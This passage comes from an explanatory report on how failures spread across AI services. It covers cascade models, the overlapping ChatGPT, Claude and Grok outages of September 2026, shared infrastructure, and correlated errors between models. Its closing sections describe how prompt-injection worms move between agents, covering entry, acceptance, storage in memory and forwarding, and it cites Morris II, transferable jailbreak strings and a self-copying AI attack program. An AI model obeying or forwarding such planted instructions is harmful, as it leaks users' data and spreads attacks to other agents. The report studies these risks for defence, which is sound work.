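A history without large failures is poor evidence that such a network is safe. *A Simple Model of Fads and Cascading Failures* (Watts, 2000), the working paper that preceded Watts's article, identified conditions under which cascades are very rare but very large, and hard to anticipate. Where most nodes are stable, nearly every small failure dies out, but the next one may start where it can spread widely. Staying within the calculated boundary doesn't guarantee safety either. The theory assumes an infinite network,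 and the 2009 study of the threshold rule found that simulated networks of 10,000 nodes sometimes collapsed well inside the zone where the theory allows no large cascade.

### Load passed to the survivors

A system can also fail because another system stops and its work shifts to those still running, even if none of that work is false or malicious. Suppose three AI providers each handle 100 requests a second and can manage 120. If one fails and its requests are split evenly between the other two, each receives 150 and fails as well. With six such providers, the five survivors would each receive 120, exactly as many as they can handle.

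Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, built a model of this process for large networks. In each time step every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route, and a node's load L is the number of routes that pass through it. Its capacity C is somewhat larger than its initial load:

C = (1 + α) × L

The tolerance α is the share of spare capacity, so α = 0.2 means 20%. When a node fails, traffic shifts to other routes, and any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails too. This repeats until no node is overloaded.

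One set of simulations used networks of about 5,000 nodes, a few of which had very many links. With 20% spare capacity, removing the busiest node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even with capacity at twice the normal load, the largest connected part shrank by more than 20%. Removing a node at random did little damage, because most nodes carried little traffic. A network in which every node had exactly three links withstood both kinds of removal with only 5% spare capacity. With the same spare capacity, an uneven network with about the same average number of links could shrink to less than 10% of its original size.

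The model was also run on maps of real networks. On a map of the Internet with 6,474 nodes, each standing for a network under one operator, the loss of one important node could disconnect more than 20% of the rest, even with 40% spare capacity. In the power grid of the western United States, stations have fairly similar numbers of links but very different loads. Removing the stations with the most links caused no large cascade, but removing one with a very high load shrank the largest connected part of the grid by more than half, even when each station's capacity was double its normal load.

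For AI services, this means that a component with few connections can be a greater risk than the most connected one. A program that checks identities might have only two connections and still be the busiest point in the network if every request passes through it. San Francisco's robotaxis had a similar bottleneck because they relied on about 70 remote dispatchers, although new demand overloaded those dispatchers, not the failure of another group.

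The model overstates the danger to real AI services in some ways. Failed nodes never recover and no request can wait, whereas a real provider can delay a meeting summary to handle an ambulance request first. Motter later showed, in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, that switching off selected nodes right after the first failure can greatly reduce the cascade. The model also understates the danger in one way, because its total traffic never grows during a failure. Real software often repeats a request that gets no answer, and three attempts at one request can triple the load.

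### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, analysed pairs of networks that depend on each other in this way. In their model, each node is paired with one node in the other network. A node works only while its partner works and it remains connected to the main body of its own network.

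When a few power stations fail, the computers that depend on them stop. Without those computers, part of the control network is cut off from the main body and stops working too. The power stations that relied on that part then fail, which breaks up the grid further. The cycle repeats until the failures stop spreading or nothing is left working.

Two coupled networks are much more fragile than one. A single random network has a large connected group of nodes as long as its nodes average more than 1 link each. Two coupled random networks of equal density each need an average of more than about 2.46 links per node.

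Coupled networks also fail more abruptly than single ones. In a single random network with an average of four links per node, the main connected group shrinks gradually as nodes fail and disappears only when about 75% of them have gone. A coupled pair with the same average collapses once about 39% of the nodes in one network have failed. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops suddenly from 31% to almost none. A single network that had lost the same 39% would still have 54% of its nodes working together.

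Highly connected nodes make a single network more robust against random failures, because they hold it together when ordinary nodes fail. They lose this advantage when two networks depend on each other, because a highly connected node in one may depend on a node with only one or two links in the other, and it fails when that node is cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links per node, coupled networks are therefore more fragile when their links are spread unevenly.

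The collapse of a pair of networks may be hard to recognise while it is under way. Close to the tipping point, a cascade takes a very large number of rounds, so many of them can remove only a few nodes each. Staff who judge each round by its size would see a series of small faults.

The model applies to AI services that help run the systems they depend on. A data centre draws power from a grid whose operator may use AI software to balance supply, and an agent that repairs failed services may need one of those services to log in. The San Francisco blackout was a partial example, because some of the robotaxis it stalled got in the way of firefighters heading to the fire that had caused the blackout.

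Most real systems depend on each other less completely than the model assumes. Data centres have backup generators, and a grid operator can usually fall back on manual control for some time. A later paper with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), treats partial dependence separately. The figures for complete dependence are best read as a warning about pairs of services in which neither has a fallback left if the other fails.

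### Why dense links can both absorb and spread a shock

Economists disagreed for years about whether banks are safer when they lend to many other banks. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, found that this depends on the size of the shock. In their model, banks owe money to one another and to outside creditors such as depositors, who have first claim on whatever a failing bank can pay.

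In a simplified example, ten banks can each absorb a loss of $10 million, and one of them fails to repay $50 million it owes to other banks. If the banks form a ring, each owing all its interbank debt to the next, the bank next to the failed one absorbs $10 million and defaults on the remaining $40 million. Three more banks fail in turn, and the one after them absorbs the last $10 million and survives. If the first bank had instead owed equal amounts to all nine others, each would have lost about $5.6 million and none would have failed.

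If the unpaid debt is $180 million, each of the nine creditors in the dense network loses $20 million and all of them fail. If the banks were instead split into two separate groups of five, only the four creditors in the affected group would fail, and the other five banks would be untouched. However, more of the loss would fall on the affected group's depositors.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this reversal. For small shocks, the network in which every bank borrows equally from every other is the most stable, and the ring is the most fragile. When shocks are too large or too numerous for the system's spare money to cover, dense lending spreads the losses, and weakly connected groups of banks are safer.

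How far this applies to AI depends on what the links carry. Dense links help when they carry work that can be divided. If one clinic's booking agent stops and leaves fifty patients without appointments, ten neighbouring clinics can take five each, as long as they have room. But if an agent sends a wrong date to ten others, each receives the whole error. The banking result that dense links can limit damage therefore doesn't hold for errors or malicious instructions.

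The economic literature contains the same contrast. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Blume and others that models contagion between banks as an epidemic, and in that work more links make a collapse more likely. Connecting AI agents so that they can share a workload usually also lets mistakes spread between them. Whether the connection is worth having depends on how often the agents share work, how often mistakes spread, and whether the operator can check what passes between the agents without blocking the work.

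### Where the models fit AI badly

All four models start from a fixed map of who is linked to whom, but links between AI agents can appear during a single task. An agent may look up another agent's card and hand that agent work within seconds, and an outage creates new links when customers switch providers. Some links never appear on a map. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), personal assistants had no direct connection and no common memory, but their users exchanged reports and other files that carried a planted instruction. In the larger simulations, the instruction reached 60–80% of the assistants, in chains of up to eight steps.

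Faults also change as they travel, so the chance of passing them on can fall or rise. It can fall because agents summarise and paraphrase. *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that a planted instruction lost detail at every step when assistants had to pass it on from memory, so the paper's main attack used an outside server to insert a fresh copy each time. The chance can also rise. In an experiment Matsuoka describes, an AI-driven program worked out a new method of attack for each computer it met, and copied itself to an average of about 20 of the 33 machines on an isolated network. The program chose its routes as it spread, so a diagram of the network would not have predicted them.

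*EVOMAL* (2026) uses a branching model to study how malicious code spreads through a library of skills that coding agents write and reuse. The paper acknowledges that its model treats every infected skill as equally contagious in every round. Its experiments ran for five rounds, too few to show whether the spread would die out or fill the library.

The assumption of independence probably causes more error. Suppose each compromised agent has six contacts and a 15% chance of passing a malicious message to each one, so R is 0.9 and every outbreak should die out. If all the agents run the same model, the same messages will tend to work on all of them. Half of all messages might then have a 30% chance of spreading to each contact, and the other half no chance. The average is still 15%, but R is 1.8 for the messages that work, and each of those has roughly a four in five chance of starting an outbreak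 that never dies out. R also doesn't count faults that reach every agent directly from a shared supplier, because no agent passed them to another.

Harm can also spread when no agent has been compromised. In the market that Wang and Saxena simulated, agents that sell when prices fall can deepen a crash, and a defense that removes compromised agents would not help.

The most basic gap is that no public map of the connections between AI agents seems to exist, whereas Motter and Lai could run their model on maps of the Internet and a power grid. Wang and Saxena try different numbers of readers without claiming that any number is typical. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an assistant receives an average of 1.2 to 4.6 files from other assistants, depending on how busy the researchers made its invented workplace.

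Guesses of this sort can produce alarming figures. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested an attack that copies itself between agents, and modelled its spread by comparing how fast agents become infected with how fast they are cleaned. The resulting reproduction number, between 21 and 32, assumes that each agent has five active contacts per cycle and that an infected agent has a 5% chance of being cleaned in that time. Matsuoka gives the attack's overall success rate in the laboratory as 63%. With that rate and the same formula, the reproduction number would fall to about 2 if half of the infected agents were cleaned in each cycle, and below 1 if 80% were.

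A single organisation could replace some of these guesses with measurements. It can count how many agents read each message on its own systems and measure how long a faulty agent runs before somebody stops it. Contacts outside the organisation are harder to count because the records belong to other firms. The clinic could have learned from its own logs that the wrong date went to the transport firm, but not that another patient needed the firm's last free car.

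## Failures shared through one data centre, provider or model

A backup only helps if it keeps working when the main service fails. Suppose a clinic can send its requests to either of two AI providers, and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for 1% of 1% of the year, or about 53 minutes.

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from something they share, such as a data centre. For 0.1% of the time, the shared part is down and takes both providers with it. The other 0.9% is independent, and those failures overlap for 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008% of the time. The clinic is therefore without a provider for about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as much as before. Engineers who study the safety of nuclear plants call the shared fraction the beta factor, β. With each provider down for a fraction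 q of the time, the formula is:

both down = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

| Arrangement | Hours a year with no provider |
|---|---|
| One provider | 88 |
| Two providers, nothing shared | 0.9 |
| Two providers, a tenth of downtime shared | 9.5 |
| Three providers, a tenth of downtime shared by all | 8.8 |
| Two providers, a hundredth of downtime shared | 1.7 |

Adding a third provider saves the clinic about 40 minutes a year, while cutting the shared fraction, β, from a tenth to a hundredth saves nearly eight hours. But the clinic has no way to look up β. Its contracts name the companies it pays, and those companies rarely tell customers whose buildings, networks and login systems they rent.

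### The outages of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same Thursday morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Grok belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which many reports still call xAI. The companies' status pages and statements give roughly this sequence, in Pacific time:

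| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 | Errors begin on several Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok goes down on the web, in its apps and for outside developers |
| About 7:30 | Users start to report trouble with ChatGPT |
| 7:43 | A routing error cuts some users off from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| 8:17 | OpenAI fixes the routing error |
| 8:50 | OpenAI reports that it has acted on further errors; most Claude models work again, but Grok is still down |
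| 9:16 | Anthropic marks Claude as recovered |
| 9:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| 10:05 | Grok recovers |

Several of these times are uncertain. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, but the start times it gives have Claude failing seven minutes before Grok. Companies often work out such times afterwards, so a seven-minute gap is weak evidence of which service failed first.

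OpenAI's recovery time is less certain. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts it at 9:15, whereas Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log, lists 9:55. OpenAI may have had two problems in succession, since Xinhua describes another period of errors after the routing fix. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from 7:43 to 9:16. If only the routing error counts, the overlap was 34 minutes.

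Many users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google never confirmed a general outage. According to IBTimes Australia, the only related problem on Google's status pages concerned newly created developer keys. People often report a working service as broken when its rivals are in the news, so Gemini probably doesn't belong on the list.

Customers learned rather late what was wrong. At Duke University, which offers its staff and students several AI services, the computing office announced a problem with OpenAI at 8:11 Pacific time. Duke IT's *AI* (2026) shows that the office added Claude to the notice at 8:29, about two hours after Claude's errors began.

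Cursor, a program that helps people write code, had problems even though it used more than one supplier of models, as most advice on outages recommends. IBTimes Australia reports that the company blamed failures at Grok and Claude, which happened within minutes of each other.

### What could link the three failures

SpaceXAI has confirmed one cause, an outage at its "Memphis compute center", but has not explained what went wrong there. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company apologised to the partners who rent computing from it but did not name them.

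Anthropic is one of those partners. In May 2026 it agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives the price as $1.25 billion a month and, citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. The site has more than 220,000 specialised AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, and Anthropic planned to use them mainly to answer its customers' requests. Customers notice within seconds when a data centre that answers requests goes down, whereas the company loses research time when the data centre is one that trains new models.

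A second Memphis site, Colossus 2, serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Cursor may therefore have depended on Memphis through Grok, through Claude and through the computing it used itself. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (measuredai, 2026) describes Cursor using the site to train a model, so its own computing there probably mattered least that morning.

A shared data centre is the most likely explanation for the Claude and Grok outages. They began minutes apart, Anthropic rented computing in Memphis, where SpaceXAI's outage occurred, and SpaceXAI admitted that its outage had affected partners. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" without naming a location. Only some Claude models had errors. Those models may have relied more heavily on Memphis, but other faults can also be limited to a few models. Anthropic also rents computing from Amazon, Google and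 others, and outsiders don't know what share of Claude's requests Memphis handles.

The shared site is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's failure. Neither Epoch AI nor measuredai lists OpenAI among the Memphis tenants, and ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour later. ITPro reports a theory among users that people locked out of Grok and Claude rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would be the kind of shifted load that Motter and Lai modelled. The theory fits the order of events, and 7:43 was mid-morning on the US East Coast, when office workers would be looking for a replacement. But OpenAI attributed the failure to a routing error and didn't mention unusual demand. Both accounts could be true, because a surge can expose a routing fault that stays hidden in lighter traffic. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its traffic for the hour before the failure.

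Coincidence is more plausible than it sounds. International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down For Thousands As Outage Also Hits Claude And Grok* reports that the tracking service IsDown has logged 192 ChatGPT incidents since October 2025. That is about four a week, so the chance that a new one starts in any given three and a half hours is about 8%. Incidents also tend to cluster, and OpenAI had already had one just after midnight that day and another the evening before. Most incidents are minor, though, and this one drew more than 340,000 reports on the outage tracker Downdetector, the most for ChatGPT in over a year. A failure that happens once a year has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of starting in a given three and a half hours. The right figure lies somewhere between these two, partly because news of the other outages may have prompted more people to file a report.

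On this evidence, a failure in one building probably took down two of the services, while the third failed by chance or because users of the other two overloaded it. No company has confirmed either explanation. Cloudflare, a network company that many websites rely on, was suspected early on but told ITPro that its services were working normally. The large cloud companies reported no outages.

Three Claude models that had failed on 3 September had errors again on 21 September. Hindustan Times' *Claude down update* mentions a brief rise in complaints about Grok at the same time. A second joint failure would strengthen the case for a shared site, but the complaints don't confirm that Grok had an outage, and Anthropic said only that it had found the cause of its own errors. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI seems to have published a full report on the causes of the September failures, so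 customers who used Claude as a backup for Grok, or the reverse, still can't tell how likely the two were to fail together.

### One entrance for every product

OpenAI has been more open about other incidents. One began on the evening of 2 June, when a settings change made an internal program repeatedly open connections to a shared system until it used up the capacity. Three products then failed in different ways (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT users couldn't log in. Requests from outside developers' programs took longer to answer. Codex turned users away with a message that they had sent too many requests, because the part that counts requests had stopped working properly. A customer's software that acted on the message would have slowed down and tried again, when it should have sent its requests elsewhere.

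Login systems are a common cause of this kind because every product needs one. A separate OpenAI write-up describes how an incompatible settings change disrupted a login service, and with it ChatGPT, Codex and the developer platform. TNOnline's *Anthropic alega 'falha de autenticação'* reports a similar failure at Anthropic on 13 November, when a fault in checking users' identities took down Claude's website, its coding tool and two other products for about two hours. A customer who kept one of these products as a fallback for another would have lost both, though the models themselves may have been working.

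According to OpenAI (2026), the failure of 23 July began during routine network maintenance at a supplier it does not name. The supplier's software extended the work to more equipment than intended and removed routes that traffic needed, so requests between OpenAI's services stopped arriving. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic then switched on in further regions and dropped legitimate traffic too. Full recovery took until 2:26 p.m., almost seven hours after the start. Two days later OpenAI had its fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

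### Amazon, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike

The best-documented shared failures began in ordinary software that AI services rely on. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, had a major failure in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* traces it to the list of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

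Several copies of one program kept the database's address list up to date, so that losing one copy would do no harm. One copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a newer list with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted it. This left the database with no address, so other programs couldn't find it, and the automatic system couldn't repair the damage. The extra copies were there for safety, but because both of these copies changed the same record, a conflict between them made the database unreachable.

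Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but the common-cause failure had set off a cascade that lasted until the following afternoon. The system that assigns work to physical servers had lost contact with many of them while the database was unreachable. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, attempts timed out before they finished, and new ones joined the queue. Staff had to hold back incoming work and restart parts of the system.

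Some customers in other parts of the world could not log in to Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, because a defect made it check their identities in Virginia. The AI search service Perplexity also went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, publicly blamed AWS. Buying models from several developers would not have kept Perplexity online.

Cloudflare stands between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out hostile traffic. On 18 November 2025 it failed for about three hours, and ChatGPT and Claude became unreachable for many users. The two services belong to competing companies and run different models in largely different data centres, but both routed their visitors through Cloudflare.

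*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* describes how the company's network failed. Cloudflare uses a machine learning model to judge whether a visitor is a person or a program, and every few minutes it sends its machines a new file listing the traits the model considers. A change in database permissions made the file list many traits twice. The software that read the file had a fixed limit of 200 traits, normally far more than it needed, and it crashed when the file exceeded the limit. At first the system alternated between producing good and bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, which delayed them. Part of Cloudflare's network failed again on 5 December, for about 25 minutes, after a change intended to protect customers from a newly discovered software flaw.

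The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 had a similar origin. The company's security software on Windows computers received a new file that described suspicious behaviour. The file's format called for 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20, and the computer crashed when the program tried to read the last one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million computers by then. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers that ran airline check-in desks and hospital records systems. Staff had to restart many of them by hand, which took some organisations days.

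Protective software was involved in the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures and in the second half of OpenAI's July outage. This is probably not a coincidence, because security tools need access to everything they guard, and their makers send updates to all customers quickly to keep up with attackers. Both practices are reasonable, but together they allow one bad file to affect a very large number of systems.

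### Data centres and the electricity grid

Data centres depend on the grid, and the grid increasingly depends on how data centres behave. This is a looser version of the two-way dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, described an example in *Incident Review: Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025). On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector on a high-voltage line failed. Automatic switches repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, which led to six short voltage disturbances in 82 seconds.

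About 60 data centres in northern Virginia, according to press reports, stopped drawing power from the grid without causing a blackout. About 1,500 megawatts of demand was lost almost at once, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors. The data centres' equipment is built to switch to batteries and generators when the voltage drops. Some of it also counts the disturbances, and after three within a minute it moves to backup power and stays there until somebody reconnects it by hand.

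A sudden loss of customers can endanger a grid, as losing a power station can, because supply and demand must match from second to second. When the data centres disconnected, voltage rose, and operators had to switch off equipment to bring it down. NERC treated the episode as a warning because operators had not expected so much demand to disappear at once, and a larger drop could push voltage or frequency far enough to disconnect power stations too. Each data centre had protected its own servers sensibly, but they all disconnected together because the same disturbance reached them and their equipment followed similar rules.

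The sites have grown since. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that the computers in Colossus 2 alone could draw 946 megawatts, and projected 1,531 megawatts for early 2027. At that size, a single site could remove as much demand as the Virginia data centres did together. The comparison is rough because the site's owner also installed gas turbines, and disconnecting the computers they power wouldn't reduce demand on the grid. In September 2025 NERC issued an alert asking grid companies to tighten how they study, connect and operate large loads of this kind.

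Power disturbances can also disable a data centre's cooling. 1GServers' *RadiusDC PHXDC01 Cooling Outage* (2026) describes how the power supply to a data centre in Phoenix fluctuated twice within 25 minutes on 12 August 2026. The second disturbance hit the same electrical systems as the first, and the building's chillers failed one after another. Servers without cooling must shut down or overheat, even if they still have electricity. Nothing suggests that this outage affected AI services, but they use the same kind of buildings, and their chips run hot. A customer who runs copies of a service at both ends of such a building could still lose both, because they share a cooling system.

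### When everyone consults the same model

Organisations can also fail together while every service is running. A model monoculture exists when many organisations rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a monoculture can lead to worse decisions overall even if the shared model is better than what each organisation used before.

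In the paper's main example, two firms hire from the same group of applicants, one after the other in random order. Each can rank the applicants with its own human reviewers or with a program that both firms can buy. The program makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers, but if both firms use it, the firm that hires second gets the program's next choice, and an excellent applicant whom the program ranked last has no other chance. If each firm uses its own reviewers, the second firm judges the applicants independently of the first.

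For example, suppose two firms are hiring from three applicants worth 2, 1 and 0 points to either firm. Errors in ranking them follow one of the patterns that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Each firm's reviewers rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and a program available to both firms does so 60% of the time. Each firm then does better with the program, whatever the other does. But if both use it, they hire applicants worth a combined 2.47 points on average, compared with 2.48 if both keep their reviewers.

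The loss is tiny, and it disappears if the program is much better than the reviewers. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap can exist, but not that it is common. Their result still matters because the trap can occur without an outage or an attack, and no firm in it has a reason to act differently.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, a suitable person who applies to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five use one program that always gives the same answer, the chance is 1 in 10. The employers make the same number of mistakes either way, but with a shared program the mistakes all fall on the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this "outcome homogenization" in *Picking on the Same Person*. The same arithmetic applies to a patient whose claim several insurers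 assess, or a tenant whose application several landlords screen.

### How often different models make the same mistake

An organisation might try to avoid shared failures by using models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps by comparing more than 350 models on two public collections of test results and a task of screening job applications. In one collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

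Models from the same developer, or with the same design, had more errors in common. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. An organisation that replaces two models with more accurate ones therefore gets fewer errors, but the new models may have a larger proportion of their errors in common.

Shared errors weaken the common safeguard of asking two models and investigating when they disagree. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of insurance claims. If their errors are independent and each picks at random from three wrong answers, they make the same mistake on 0.33% of claims. Suppose instead that when one is wrong, the other is wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. They then make the same mistake on 3% of claims, nine times as many. The 60% comes from Kim and colleagues,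 while the other rates are invented. The second model still catches 70% of the first one's errors, so the check remains worth having, but an organisation that assumed independence would expect it to catch almost 97%.

Flawed test questions can make models seem to share more errors than they do. If the official key has a wrong answer, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test, contain mistakes. The effect would be strongest among accurate models, since flawed questions make up more of their supposed errors. It may explain part of the pattern that Kim and colleagues found, but probably not the agreement among weaker models, which get many sound questions wrong.

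Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a different measure that adjusts for the agreement expected between accurate models. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model grading others gives higher marks to those that resemble it. A check by another company's model is therefore less independent than it appears.

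Models also give similar answers to questions that have no right or wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Models from different developers repeatedly produced the same few ideas, and comparing time to a river was especially common. This similarity is harmless in a metaphor, but it could matter if thousands of firms ask models for a password, an investment plan or an evacuation route.

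None of these studies measured errors in working services. Companies give their agents different instructions, documents and tools, which should make their mistakes less alike, but they also buy from a small number of developers, which tends to make their mistakes more alike. The models in the 2025 studies are now old, but the finding that better models share more errors gives little reason to expect newer models to make independent errors.

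### One flaw, many users

Shared errors are useful to attackers because a method that fools one model can be used against everyone who relies on it. Suppose it costs $50,000 to find such a method, and each victim brings in $20. If 20,000 users are spread evenly over 20 models, and each model takes a different method to fool, an attack on one model earns at most $20,000, which is less than it costs. If all 20,000 users rely on one model, the same attack can earn $400,000.

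Using different models makes an attack harder only if a method that works on one fails on the others. Zou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used freely available models to search for strings of text that made a model comply with harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models whose workings they couldn't inspect. The strings succeeded in 66% of attempts against Google's PaLM-2 but only 2.1% against Anthropic's Claude. All of these models have since been replaced. The gap suggests that a different model can provide good protection or almost none, and that a customer would have to test the particular pair.

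Security researchers had a similar argument about Windows. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer and colleagues warned that one flaw could endanger most of the world's computers because nearly all of them ran Microsoft's software. Birman and Schneider saw uniformity more favourably in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They argued that many attacks succeed because systems are badly set up, and that it is easier to set up many identical systems well than many different ones.

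Their reply is stronger for AI models in one respect. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can fix a flaw once, and every customer gets the fix with their next request, whereas Windows users had to install an update and often put it off. A large provider can also afford specialists that twenty small ones could not. If the twenty models in the example all had the same flaw, attackers could keep exploiting it at the slowest provider long after the others had fixed it. But a bad fix spreads as quickly as a good one, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update.

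Diversity also costs money. A clinic with two providers needs two contracts and must test its instructions on both models, then retest them after each update. Even then, the two models may fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson found this problem in ordinary software in 1986, when they had 27 programmers write the same program separately. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, apparently because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

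A second provider improves availability but can weaken confidentiality. A clinic that can use either of two providers keeps running unless both fail, but if both hold its patients' records, a break-in at either one exposes them. If each provider has an independent 1% chance of a break-in each year, the clinic's annual risk rises from 1% to almost 2%. The clinic can avoid most of that increase by giving the backup provider only the data needed to book appointments. Booking can then continue during an outage without giving the backup provider patients' diagnoses.

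## Malicious instructions and programs that copy themselves

An attacker who finds text that fools a model still has to deliver it to each victim. If the text also makes every agent that obeys it send it on, it reaches more victims without further work by the attacker. Such an attack can be text alone, which spreads through agents that are already running, or a program that breaks into computers and brings an AI model with it. The program is much harder to build.

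### Why models obey text they were only meant to read

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. A clinic's booking agent, for example, receives the clinic's instructions, a patient's request and the e-mail it is answering in a single sequence. Software puts markers between the parts, and developers train the model to give the operator's part more weight. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes this approach. The training makes the model likely to ignore an order in an e-mail, but nothing inside the model guarantees that it will.

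Older software had a similar weakness. Some websites put visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor could type a command in place of a name and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), warned that language models have no such separation and may never get a complete one.

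Separation is hard partly because a useful agent has to act on what it reads. If a patient e-mails to ask for an appointment on Friday instead, the booking agent should arrange it. If the same e-mail asks for the names of Friday's other patients, the agent should refuse. The two requests differ only in what the sender is entitled to ask, so a filter that removed all requests would also remove the ones the agent is meant to handle.

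### From entry to effect

To spread, a planted instruction has to enter a system, be accepted by a model, stay there long enough to be useful, and then move on. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced similar steps through 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems.

Entry requires only that an agent read something the attacker wrote, such as an e-mail, a web page or a shared file. The attacker doesn't need an account at the clinic. Acceptance happens when the model treats the text as an instruction, and most published success rates measure only this step.

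Storage happens when the agent saves the instruction in its memory, its notes or a record that other agents use. Yang and colleagues point out that stored text can restore the attacker's influence after the original exchange has ended. Deleting the e-mail doesn't remove the instruction if the agent has already copied it into its notes.

Forwarding a malicious instruction copies it to another agent and can make it more convincing. When the clinic's booking agent summarises a stranger's e-mail for the insurer's agent, the summary may omit where the request came from. The insurer's agent then receives a message from the clinic, which it has good reason to trust.

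The effect is whatever the attacker wanted, such as a leaked record or a false payment, and it can come at any time. If the instruction does nothing visible for a month, staff have no reason to look for it.

A made-up example shows why storage matters so much. Suppose an infected assistant writes to eight others a day. Filters let 80% of its messages through, a quarter of the assistants that read one obey it, and half of those include a full copy in what they write next. Each message then has a 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 10% chance of producing another carrier. If the assistant forgets the instruction after a day, it produces an average of 0.8 new carriers (R = 0.8), and the spread should die out. If it saves the instruction and nobody notices for three days, it writes to 24 assistants and R is 2.4, even though the model is no easier to fool.

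### The experiments of 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built the best-known example, an e-mail worm named Morris II after a program that slowed much of the early Internet in 1988. A worm is a program that spreads between computers without anyone having to open it. Hindustan Times' *What does the world’s first AI worm mean for you?* describes Morris II as joint work by Cornell, the Technion in Israel and the software company Intuit, carried out in a controlled environment.

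*Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), by Cohen and colleagues, tested assistants that search old e-mails for background when drafting a reply. An e-mail containing a malicious instruction could sit in the mailbox until such a search retrieved it. The model then copied the instruction into its reply, along with private information, and the recipient's assistant stored the reply in its own mailbox. The tests used Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA, a free model that also reads images. Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that caught every worm message in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary ones, which would mean about 15 false alarms a day for a clinic that receives 1,000 e-mails daily.

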